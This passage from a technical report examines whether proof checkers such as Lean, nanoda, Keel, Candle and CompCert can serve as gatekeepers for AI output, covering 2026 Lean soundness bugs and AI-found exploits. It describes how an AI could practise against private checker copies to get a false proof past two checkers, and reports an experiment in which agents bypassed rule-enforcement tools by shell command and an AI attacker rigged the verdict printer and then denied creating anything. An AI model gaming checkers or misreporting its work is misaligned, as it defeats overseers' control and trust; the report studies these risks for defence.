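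The proof exploited a flaw in how Lean handles nested types. In Lean, an author can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members, and the new type may appear inside another one, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To handle such a definition, the proof kernel generates a specialised copy of the outer type. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that if the outer type had a parameter it never used, the copy omitted that parameter. The kernel checked the copy, so it never checked the expression the author had supplied for the missing parameter. An author could therefore supply an ill-formed expression and use it to prove False. The vulnerability record, Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844*, classes this as type confusion, meaning that a program handles a value of one type as if it belonged to another.

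Nanoda did check that place, but it had a different bug. When an expression takes one field out of a record, the checker must confirm that the record is of the type the expression names, and the old version of nanoda did not. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place Lean did not check. Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's bug, which was fixed a week before anyone reported Lean's. According to De Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that both bugs were found when they were because models strong enough to find such bugs had become available.

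On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day in *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. Brossard, who separately built a demonstration that proved 0 = 1, also complained that the Lean project had no published security policy and no private channel for reports. Everyone could therefore read about the bug at the same time, including anyone who wanted to exploit it before others updated.

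The developers conceded that the bug worked even through comparator. But de Moura concluded that checking with an independent proof kernel "still works", because Kumar needed two distinct bugs, and he advised users to keep both programs up to date. An up-to-date nanoda did reject the proof, but lean4lean had inherited Lean's flaw along with its code. Brossard quotes de Moura as predicting "This is going to keep happening", because AIs are so good at exploiting soundness bugs.

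In the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, declined to gloat about Lean's bugs because people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. His question is a good one, because a proof kernel that only compared symbols, like the 300-line Metamath checker, would have no nested types to mishandle. Lean's kernel also generates reasoning rules for new types, decides whether two expressions compute to the same result, and does arithmetic on very large numbers. These jobs make Lean more convenient or faster, but by September people had found problems in all of them.

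### More routes to False in August

After the Collatz affair, the developers searched the proof kernel for similar mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve resulting changes. Five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one. The others mostly added precautions. Only two of the five bugs could let a false proof through comparator, and only if the user had not turned on a second checker such as nanoda. One was the Collatz bug. In the other, the kernel failed to recognise some expressions that could turn out to mean Prop, Lean's name for the type of all propositions.

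Mistakes about Prop are dangerous because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. For most purposes it matters only that a proof exists, but treating proofs as equal means that it must be impossible to extract data from them. If a proposition had two proofs, one containing the value "true" and the other "false", and these values could be extracted, they would have to be equal because the proofs are equal. True would then equal false, which is a contradiction. The proof kernel has to prevent every way of extracting data from a proof, and several of the 2026 bugs were cases it missed.

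Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, all found with the company's internal models. The developers first released the fixes on 21 August, documented in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), and described them again on 14 September in its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). All three needed a deliberately constructed input, but anyone relying on a gatekeeper would have to assume that its AI might look for one.

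**Order-dependent equality checks.** The proof kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones. It might confirm that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, yet fail to confirm that *a* = *c*. To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups. Once it had confirmed the first two, all three expressions were in one group, so it would then confirm that *a* = *c*. The result of a check therefore depended on which checks had run before it.

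The problem was that the proof kernel could give different answers at different moments, although the later answer was not wrong in itself. For each new type, the kernel builds a rule called a recursor, used for reasoning about the type's members case by case. A crafted input could change an answer while the kernel was building a recursor, so that the rule's statement no longer matched what it computed. This mismatch made it possible to prove False. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of each pair compared. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits for this flaw, and nanoda rejected both. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that the flaw went back at least to version 4.28.0.

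Before allowing data to be extracted from a value, the proof kernel checks whether the value's type is a proposition. When it could not simplify the type far enough to tell, it treated the type as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the input, and so skipped the guard against extracting data from proofs. Nanoda accepted the false proof as well. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug, even though it is descended from the official code. They found a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel and repaired it separately.

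The third flaw was in the Lean runtime, which the proof kernel runs on. The runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object to determine when to free its memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the 32-bit counter so that it wrapped around to small values. The runtime would then free an object that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to produce a proof of False. Nanoda was unaffected because it does not use the Lean runtime.

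| Flaw | Who found it | First fixed | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check for undefined variables in one kind of declaration | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 July | Comparator's separate process already prevented it |
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | Kumar, with AI assistance | 28 July | Old nanoda fooled by an unrelated bug, current nanoda not; lean4lean affected |
| Stored equalities gave inconsistent answers | Selsam, with OpenAI models | 21 August | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
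| Unclear type treated as "not a proposition" | Selsam, with OpenAI models | 21 August | Nanoda fooled; lean4lean probably not |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI models | 21 August | Nanoda unaffected |

The August patch also dealt with bugs in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Lean's proof kernel relies on GMP, and versions before 6.3.0 can produce wrong results in rare cases. The portable Linux releases of Lean had been using version 6.1.2. No proof about Lean's logic would have revealed this problem, because the bugs were in GMP's code. The developers now require the newer version and make the kernel reject numbers that take up more than 128 MB, to avoid sizes that few people have tested. They also added a check on each recursor that the kernel generates, which might catch a future bug of the same kind.

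### The arithmetic of two checkers

Adding a second checker seems to multiply the protection. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 100 bad proofs, at random and independently. A bad proof then gets past both with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. For honest mistakes this is excellent. An author who submits one mistaken proof is almost certain to hear about it.

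A dishonest author can keep trying. If each attempt is a fresh draw, the chance that at least one of *N* bad proofs gets past both checkers is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

The probability is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and 99% after 46,000. With one checker, it would reach 63% after 100 attempts. The second checker is worth having because the author needs 100 times as many attempts, but 46,000 is not many for a program.

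The author may need fewer than 10,000 attempts. Lean and nanoda are both public, so an AI with a computer could practise on private copies and attack each one separately. It would need about 100 attempts on average to find a flaw in the first checker and another 100 to find one in the second. If it could then build a single proof that used both flaws, the total would be about 200. With *k* checkers, the number of attempts would grow like 100 × *k* instead of 100ᵏ. A single proof can't always use both flaws, but Kumar's disproof shows that it sometimes can.

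The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because people who write checkers for the same logic read the same descriptions of it and find the same parts difficult. Five of the 2026 flaws, including the unnamed Prop bug and those in the table, mattered to anyone using Lean's proof kernel to check an untrusted proof in a separate process. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught four of them but had the fifth flaw itself. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but if nanoda accepted one in five of the bad proofs that fooled Lean, the chance of a bad proof passing both would be 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 500.

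Two checkers are more useful as an alarm that goes off when they disagree. In the example above, the probability that exactly one of them accepts a bad proof is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1 in 50. If the AI has to make every attempt on the live gatekeeper, and the operator shuts the system down at the first disagreement, the AI's chance of getting a bad proof past both checkers is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0199, or about half of one per cent. This advantage disappears if the AI can practise elsewhere, or if operators get used to harmless disagreements and stop investigating them.

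### Whether people would notice a false proof

Experts recognized within days that the Collatz disproof was false. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether experts would do as well next time. Max bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, gets the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still takes 48 hours or more to expose. The proof could exploit a bug or state a theorem subtly different from the intended one. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, bets that this won't happen.

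Both expect more soundness bugs and expect AI models to exploit them. Max's reason is the problem ARIA raised, that training rewards a proof that exploits a bug as much as a valid one. Max wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were first found during training rather than in a deliberate search. A model that learned to beat both the checker and whatever was monitoring it would probably also be good at fooling people.

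Thomas relies on experts examining a proof once somebody becomes suspicious of it. Whatever an attacker does inside the sandbox, the result has to leave it as a file of plain data, which experts can load safely and inspect in many ways. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, the elaborator immediately rejects the malformed type from the Collatz proof if somebody writes it as ordinary source code. Thomas worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, since language models can easily write 100 million lines of code.

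Thomas may well win the bet, but that would be little reason to trust a gatekeeper. People examined the claimed Collatz proof closely because the problem is famous. They would not look as closely at a certificate that a grid operator can safely move load from one line to another, and the gatekeeper would have released the action long before 48 hours had passed. Expert scrutiny is valuable in mathematics because a mistaken theorem can be withdrawn, but the check has to be right the first time when an action cannot be undone.

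### What now rests on Lean

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits found another flaw while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the flaw, in one of Lean's text-handling functions outside the proof kernel, made the editor show its blue check marks beside a nonsense proof.

By late November the official proof kernel had reached version 4.35.0. In the tests that accompany Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, it rejects all 97 bad proofs and accepts all 150 good ones. Nanoda also rejects all 97 bad proofs, and accepts 148 of the good ones. These results are good evidence that the developers have fixed the flaws they know about, but weaker evidence about other flaws, because some of the bad proofs were included because an earlier version accepted similar ones.

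The site sets no correct answer for another 30 tests, and the official proof kernel and nanoda disagree on five of them. Nobody has shown that any of the five leads to a proof of False, but they make it harder to say what a correct checker for Lean would be. Thomas wishes Lean had a complete written theory to compare a checker against, so that its logic was no longer defined by "whatever the kernel accepts".

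Meanwhile, people now depend on Lean for much larger results. Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops it, lists several from August and September: certificates from OpenAI for progress on ten research problems, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic, and a new bound on the gaps between prime numbers. Computational Complexity reports that two groups working on the equations of fluid flow relied on Lean in September, and that one, led by Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because the Lean check had not finished.

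The largest is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people trust such a proof partly because programmers have written Lean's proof kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

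Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the proof without an error. Nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and a newer checker, con-leche, in just over three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Lean4lean also accepted every file, after Sutherland raised a computation limit that five of them had reached. Sutherland confirmed that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November the official proof kernel was still rechecking the complete export, according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the other checkers had finished and found no errors.

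The Lean and Mathlib communities had announced their "full confidence" in the proof the day before. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. They had worked from an inert export, so no metaprogram in the original files could interfere. They had also used con-leche and another checker, con-ron, both of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

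## Proof checkers that have themselves been verified

A formal proof that con-leche or con-ron cannot accept an incorrect proof depends on the program that checked it and on the definition of "incorrect" that somebody wrote. Verifying a checker therefore replaces trust in the checker's code with trust in that program and that definition. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much people still have to trust afterwards, and on whether an adversary can attack it.

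An older approach is to make the checker so small that nobody needs a proof about it.

### What a small checker buys

Metamath takes this approach about as far as it can go. The 300-line Python checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite has almost no logic built in. A Metamath file contains its own axioms and rules, and the checker only substitutes expressions for variables and compares the results symbol by symbol. Several of the bugs that made Lean's proof kernel accept a proof of False in 2026 could not occur in such a program. A second checker is also easy to write because the description of the language is short.

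A 300-line checker written in Python still depends on the Python interpreter, which is a far larger program. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verification research, cites Robert Pollack's 1998 argument that even a compact checker is hard to trust if the language it is written in has complicated rules. A Metamath checker also accepts whatever axioms the file contains, so a gatekeeper would have to choose the axioms itself and reject any that the AI added. Simple checkers tend to need longer certificates, too. The survey explains that a proof assistant that can calculate can confirm that 10 = 2 × 5 without recording any steps, while one that can't needs every step written out.

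A simple checker can also just be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found this in checkers for one of the easiest kinds of certificate. The certificates come from SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a set of true-or-false conditions hold together. Take these four conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not-*y*
3. not-*x* or *y*
4. not-*x* or not-*y*

No choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four lines, and a certificate can show this in two steps. The first step adds "*x*" as line 5 and cites lines 1 and 2, because if *x* were false, line 1 would require *y* to be true and line 2 would require it to be false. The second step derives a contradiction and cites lines 5, 3 and 4, because once *x* is true, line 3 requires *y* to be true and line 4 requires it to be false. Each step lists the lines it needs, so the checker never has to search for them.

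Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used proof checker, accepted a final step that cited no lines, and so wrongly verified that a solvable set of conditions had no solution. Another checker, drat-trim, followed a convention of the C programming language and read numbers with a leading zero as base eight. It therefore took −010 to mean −8 rather than −10 and found a contradiction that was not there. Careful readers could have caught either mistake, but people already relied on both tools.

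### A verified checker inside Linux

Linux already has something close to a gatekeeper. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its operating-system kernel, for example to handle network traffic. An unsafe program could compromise the whole machine, so Linux analyses each one before running it. The analysis is cautious and rejects some safe programs. The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a research project, modifies Linux so that users can answer a rejection with a proof, which a checker inside the kernel then examines. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) presents a verified replacement for that checker.

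One of their examples is a program that writes *u* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then writes at most 800 − *u* more bytes after them. The total cannot exceed 800. But Linux tracks the two lengths separately, knows only that each is between 0 and 800, and concludes that the total might reach 1,600. To get the program accepted, the user has to show that the following formula can never be true:

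φ = (0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800) and not (*u* + (800 − *u*) ≤ 800).

The certificate for the full version of this formula has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It assumes φ and derives False.

The main theorem, soundness, is that Keel accepts a certificate only if no values of the variables make φ true. The proof uses the invariant that every line derived so far is true whenever φ is true. This holds at the start, when there are no lines, and Cai and colleagues proved that each of Keel's 50 rules preserves it. If the last line is False, φ can never be true, because False would then have to be true as well.

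Keel never reads or writes outside its own data, frees all the memory it takes, and leaves the rest of the Linux kernel's memory unchanged. This holds even if the kernel refuses a request for memory halfway through a check.

Even if a certificate cannot make a checker accept a false claim, it might make the checker run forever. Keel starts with a work budget proportional to the size of its input and subtracts from the budget before any loop whose length depends on that input. If the budget runs out, Keel rejects the certificate. Each unit covers at most a fixed number *R* of basic operations, so a check that starts with a budget of *W* ends within *R* × *W* operations. A second budget limits memory in the same way. None of the 1,891 test certificates exhausted either budget.

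### From a Lean proof to C code

Lean programs need Lean's runtime, which cannot run inside the Linux kernel. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote the checker twice. The first version is an ordinary Lean function, which they proved sound. The second is in EmbC, a small subset of C that they defined inside Lean. Wherever C leaves an operation undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, an EmbC program gets stuck. They proved that the EmbC version never gets stuck, and that it accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. A 268-line program then prints the EmbC version as 6,616 lines of C.

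Nobody has proved the printing program correct. To check that EmbC describes C properly, Cai and colleagues proved that it agrees with Clight, a formal model of C from the verified compiler CompCert. They also tested Keel and BCF's checker on about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, which is evidence that the compiled program behaves as the proof assumes.

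The theorems about Keel use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the comparison with Clight adds two more, about external functions and embedded assembly code. The published list of trusted parts is longer and includes the part of Linux that writes φ, the definition of arithmetic on fixed-width numbers, the meaning of EmbC, the assumed behaviour of seven Linux functions, the printing program and the C compiler. If Linux wrote the wrong φ, Keel would correctly check a proof of the wrong statement.

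The list leaves out Lean's proof kernel, although everything depends on it. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and the proofs, and rely on Lean rather than the AI tools for correctness. That is reasonable if Lean is sound, but after the summer of 2026 it would be prudent to recheck the proofs with an independent checker.

### The bugs that Keel replaced

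While formalising BCF's checker, which is about 5,500 lines of C, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. The simplest was that the checker accepted any equation under two kinds of proof step. Legitimate certificates often used these steps, which made up 7.2% of all steps checked in BCF's own evaluation. Six of the other bugs were unsound rules, four were missing checks, and two were memory errors. One memory error came from comparing the depth of a search with the wrong limit, which let a deeply nested certificate overwrite memory beyond the end of an array.

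One unsound rule is correct for ordinary whole numbers but can fail for the fixed-size numbers in a computer. Under the rule, *y* × *a* < *x* × *a* exactly when *x* and *y* differ, *a* is not zero, and the statements "*y* < *x*" and "*a* > 0" are both true or both false. Suppose the numbers are signed 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, and let *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2. The product 64 × 2 is 128, which does not fit and wraps round to −128, so *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a*, which is 0. But the three conditions are not all met, because "64 < 0" is false and "2 > 0" is true. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one, and a certificate can use this to refute any φ.

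Cai and colleagues discovered this when Lean rejected their proof of the rule. Their repair requires enough bits to hold the product. They forged certificates and tried them on real kernels. Linux with BCF's checker accepted them, but Linux with Keel rejected them. Two of the 13 bugs turned up only in the random tests, not through attempting a proof, and one of those two was in code that printed error messages.

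Despite its guarantees, Keel checked certificates 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall, and it loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 test files. It is also easier to extend than a small unverified checker, where each new rule adds code that people must trust. Keel stores its rewriting rules in a table, and each entry needs its own proof. Adding 13 rules took 633 lines of Lean and changed only the table in the C code. ARIA wants checkers that are fast and therefore large, and Keel is good evidence that a checker can grow without a matching increase in what people must trust.

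### Checkers written by agents that may cheat

Cai and colleagues chose the theorems and directed the AI tools. Philipp gave AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, far more of the work and assumed that any of them might cheat. An agent could weaken a specification until it meant nothing, insert a command that makes the verifier assume what it should prove, edit the tests, or falsely report success. Philipp wants the system to withstand an agent that acts like an adversary rewarded for passing, but does not suppose that the agents have a hidden plan. The threat model excludes attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

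The agents built checkers for the answers of several kinds of solver, with two checkers for most certificate formats. One is generated automatically from a specification and soundness proof in Isabelle. The other is a faster Rust program, which other agents verified with a tool called Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, which the implementing agents may not change afterward.

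Verus depends on a large solver, Z3, which is the kind of program that Philipp set out not to trust. The agents therefore modified Z3 to produce certificates and checked all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed for the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. The Rust checkers checked their own proofs, but this was not circular because every certificate also had to pass a checker from Isabelle, which does not depend on Verus.

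Philipp publishes a list of what remains trusted, with line counts:

| Trusted code | Non-blank lines | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---:|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | Yes |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 | Yes |
| Parsers and surrounding code for the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 | No |
| Parser for one of the Rust checkers | 1,659 | No |
| Input and output code for the Rust checkers | 1,150 | No |
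| Tools that enforce the rules on agents | 1,357 | No |

The total is about 14,900 lines, of which people review about 5,100. That is far less reading than the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust that the agents wrote. But untrusted agents wrote the other 9,800 lines, which nobody has proved correct and no person has reviewed. Philipp relies on second implementations and heavy testing for most of this code. The list also includes Isabelle's proof kernel, several compilers and Verus's Rust translator, which has three known soundness bugs.

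Philipp tested the system's defences with planted defects and found that the unread code was the weak part. The verified checker rejected all five false certificates, but the tools that enforce the rules had six gaps. For example, agents could not edit a protected specification in the usual way but could overwrite it with a shell command. In another case, an AI attacker changed the trusted function that prints the verdict so that, on a hidden signal, it announced success for a proof the checker had rejected. The attacker then reported that it had created nothing.

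Later fixes stopped every planted defect, but they were written with those defects in mind. The enforcement tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could probably find another way to bypass them. Using two checkers and several reviewers also helps less than it might, because nearly all the agents use the same model and may share its blind spots.

The theorems are also narrower than Keel's. They guarantee that an accepted answer is right, but a checker that secretly copied its input to another channel would still satisfy them. That omission could be serious for a gatekeeper, whose input comes from an AI that people are trying to contain.

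### Candle's chain of theorems

Candle has a more complete guarantee than either, and it is a whole interactive theorem prover. It is a copy of HOL Light, a small proof assistant for higher-order logic, in which statements can range over functions and properties as well as individual objects. According to Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022), in *Candle*, every fact that the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. They proved this in another proof assistant, HOL4, by joining several theorems:

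1. **The rules are sound.** Higher-order logic has a formal definition of truth, and each rule leads only from true statements to true statements.
2. **The proof kernel follows the rules.** The functions that create theorems in Candle carry out only those steps.
3. **The source code matches the functions.** A tool translates the functions into a programming language called CakeML and, for each translation, produces a proof that the code computes the same results.
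4. **The rest of the prover cannot forge a theorem.** Whatever program a user types in, it can obtain a theorem only by calling the proof kernel.
5. **The machine code behaves like the source code.** This comes from the verified CakeML compiler.

Other provers of this type depend on their programming language to stop users from forging theorems. In *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, Abrahamsson (2022) instead identified a short list of conditions that together rule out forgery and showed that Candle meets them. This is worth doing because a Lean metaprogram gave Lean a negative "natural number". Myreen, Owens and Kumar had verified versions of the proof kernel's functions in *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light* (2013), but the theorem did not cover the whole prover until nine years later.

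The theorem covers only what Candle "exports", meaning what it sends through a special output channel that the proof kernel controls. A user's program can still print "False is a theorem" on the screen. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the special channel also goes to the screen by default, and that users can redirect it by editing a C file. A gatekeeper using Candle would have to redirect the channel, because otherwise the AI could print a fake verdict beside the real ones. Alternatively, it could use a simpler program from Abrahamsson's thesis, which reads a recorded proof from a file and reports whether it is valid. That program's soundness theorem also covers its machine code.

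Abrahamsson also added a fast method of calculation to Candle's proof kernel and proved it sound. Designers of unverified provers have to choose between calculating slowly and trusting more code. Lean's designers chose to trust more code, which is why its proof kernel is so large.

Candle's users still have to trust HOL4, whose proof kernel is not verified. But HOL4 had a much easier task than a gatekeeper's checker, which has to check new certificates from a possible adversary every day. HOL4 checked one proof by researchers who wanted the proof to be right, so a bug in HOL4 would matter only if they had triggered it by accident and it had hidden a real mistake in Candle. Moving trust from a program like the gatekeeper's checker to one like HOL4 is a large gain, though a smaller one when AI agents also write the proofs about the checker.

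### Gödel's limit

Calling a proof checker correct can mean that the program follows the rules of its logic exactly, which people can prove even within that same logic. It can also mean that everything the program accepts is true, which further requires that the rules never lead to a contradiction.

The stronger claim conflicts with Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. By this theorem, a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Suppose a logic *L* of this kind could prove that a complete checker for *L* accepts only true statements. Because False is not true, *L* could also prove that the checker never accepts a proof of False. That would be a proof in *L* that *L* is consistent, which is possible only if *L* is inconsistent.

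Keel avoids the problem because its logic is weak. Each formula has a finite number of variables with a fixed number of bits, so it has finitely many cases, and Lean can easily prove that the rules are sound for all of them. Candle still has the problem because its soundness proof is written in HOL4, which uses essentially the same logic. The proof therefore has to assume something HOL4 cannot prove, that there is a universe of sets large enough to give every statement of higher-order logic a meaning. Standard set theory does prove this, but then people have to trust standard set theory, and proving its consistency would need an even stronger theory.

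Logicians still find such relative proofs useful, because they reduce trust in a new logic to trust in a familiar one. Ringer and colleagues describe work by Bruno Barras on set-theoretic models of the logic beneath Rocq, and a proof by Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu that Isabelle's extensions to higher-order logic are consistent if higher-order logic is. A logic's proof of its own consistency would be no more reassuring, since an inconsistent logic can prove any statement, including that it is consistent.

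Some new logics have turned out to contain contradictions. Bertrand Russell found one in Gottlob Frege's system in 1901, and in 1972 Jean-Yves Girard found one in the first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, an ancestor of Lean's logic. But set theory and higher-order logic have since had decades of intense use without anyone finding a contradiction in their standard forms. The false theorems of 2026 and the forged certificates that BCF's checker accepted resulted from programs that did not follow their logic correctly. A gatekeeper's designers can reduce the remaining risk by choosing the weakest logic that is sufficient. For example, proving that a power line stays below its limit requires some arithmetic but not an infinite hierarchy of sets.

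## Compilers and runtimes: CompCert, CakeML and lean-zip

A gatekeeper's checker normally starts as source code, which no processor can run directly. A compiler has to translate the source into machine code. While the program runs, it also needs a runtime, which is supporting code for jobs such as managing memory. Cai and colleagues proved Keel's source code sound but still had to list the C compiler among the things people must trust.

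*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. The version of the widely used compiler GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 translated this function into machine code that returned true. The source code was correct, so a proof about it would have been valid. But a gatekeeper that used the same comparison to check whether a power line's limit of 1 unit exceeded its load of 255 would have approved the load.

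### What a compiler-correctness theorem states

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its translations are faithful. CompCert's manual defines the behaviour of a program as, in essence, the sequence of its input and output operations, together with whether and how it ends. Suppose the compiler turns a source program *S* into a translated program *T* without reporting an error, and *S* never does anything that the C language leaves undefined. The theorem is then that every behaviour of *T* is one that *S* allows:

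Beh(*T*) ⊆ Beh(*S*).

The two sets need not be equal, because C sometimes leaves the compiler a choice. If a program can print either "AB" or "BA", depending on which part runs first, the translation may always print "AB".

A proof about the source now carries over. Let Σ be the set of acceptable behaviours. If somebody has proved that Beh(*S*) ⊆ Σ, then

Beh(*T*) ⊆ Beh(*S*) ⊆ Σ.

CompCert's developers used Rocq to prove that the output of each of the compiler's 15 verified stages behaves as its input allows, then combined these proofs to establish the theorem. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem. CompCert is useful because it accepts almost all of C and produces code that runs only about 10% slower than GCC's at a basic level of optimisation.

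The definition of behaviour leaves out time and memory use. A compiled checker could therefore leak secrets through its timing, a risk Lampson described in 1973, without violating the theorem.

The condition about undefined behaviour also matters. Yang and colleagues mention a safety check in Native Client, Google's sandbox for untrusted programs. After a routine rewrite, the check shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing. C allows a correct compiler to do the same, so the proof about the source has to rule out undefined behaviour first, as Keel's does.

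### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong, most likely one that disagreed with the majority.

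This works only if each program has a single correct answer. Csmith had to generate programs that avoided the C standard's 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and did not depend on any of the 52 other points where the standard lets the compiler choose. It analysed each fragment before adding it, and inserted checks where analysis was not enough.

The team reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another major open-source compiler. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off. The team estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find. These bugs were accidental, and a deliberately corrupted compiler could do much more harm.

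Voting worked better here than it did with Lean's proof checkers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest this is because most bugs are in the stages that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly from one compiler to another. This is a good reason to build a gatekeeper's checker with two unrelated compilers and compare the verdicts. The argument is weaker against an adversary, because Csmith did not search specifically for programs that two compilers would miscompile in the same way.

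The team used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. In earlier versions, they had found six in the unverified front end, which reads the C text and works out the type of each value. One of these made CompCert mishandle a comparison between −1 and a value that could only be 0 or 1.

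Two more bugs concerned the PowerPC processor. CompCert's model of the processor omitted the lower limit of −32,768 on an instruction's 16-bit field, so CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in that field to reserve 44,432 bytes. The assembler, a separate program that turns the compiler's text output into machine code, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, whereas 49 of the 79 GCC bugs were in the equivalent part.

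CompCert's main developer responded by verifying more of the front end. According to CompCert's website, engineers qualified the compiler in March 2026 for a flight computer on ATR 42/72 aircraft, the first time that using a compiler had earned credit towards certifying critical avionics software.

### What CompCert itself trusts

About 90% of CompCert's algorithms have proofs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the rest and what the proofs assume.

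| Trusted part | Its job | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Checks the correctness proof | About one critical bug a year on average, but none that explains a bug in CompCert |
| Extraction tool and OCaml compiler | Turn the verified functions into a program that runs | No known wrong translations |
| Front end, apart from the parser and type checker | Prepares the C text for the verified stages | Gave an array 3 bytes instead of 4 |
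| Formal definition of C | Fixes what the source means | Treated some bits as undefined after a program had set them |
| Expansion of compound instructions | Replaces "copy this block" with real instructions | Wrong copying code on four types of processor |
| Printing of instructions | Writes the result as text | Printed "nand" as "and" |
| Assembler and linker | Produce and join the machine code | Outside the proof |
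| Memory allocator | Supplies memory on request | CompCert's model assumes that memory never runs out |

Most of the bugs were in the code that expands and prints instructions. CompCert-KVX, a version for another processor, printed "and" instead of "nand" ("not and"), which reverses every bit of the answer. The error had gone unnoticed because few programs use the instruction, and random testing exposed it.

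Another group of errors happened to have no effect. When CompCert expands a compound instruction, the new code may overwrite some of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation. The formal specification has to list those registers, but for several processors it omitted some. CompCert kept nothing important in the omitted registers. If somebody had added an optimisation that did, every proof would still have succeeded and the compiler would have produced incorrect code.

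Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academic researchers work hard to remove the extraction tool from the trusted base, although the tool has caused no known wrong translations. They would rather see systematic tests of the printing code and a comparison of CompCert's processor models with real processors. Their advice is sensible for catching honest mistakes.

The proofs of separate components also have to make compatible assumptions. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, on why it does not rely on CompCert. He explains that the two proofs use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they assume the same meaning for C.

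### Running a compiler inside the logic

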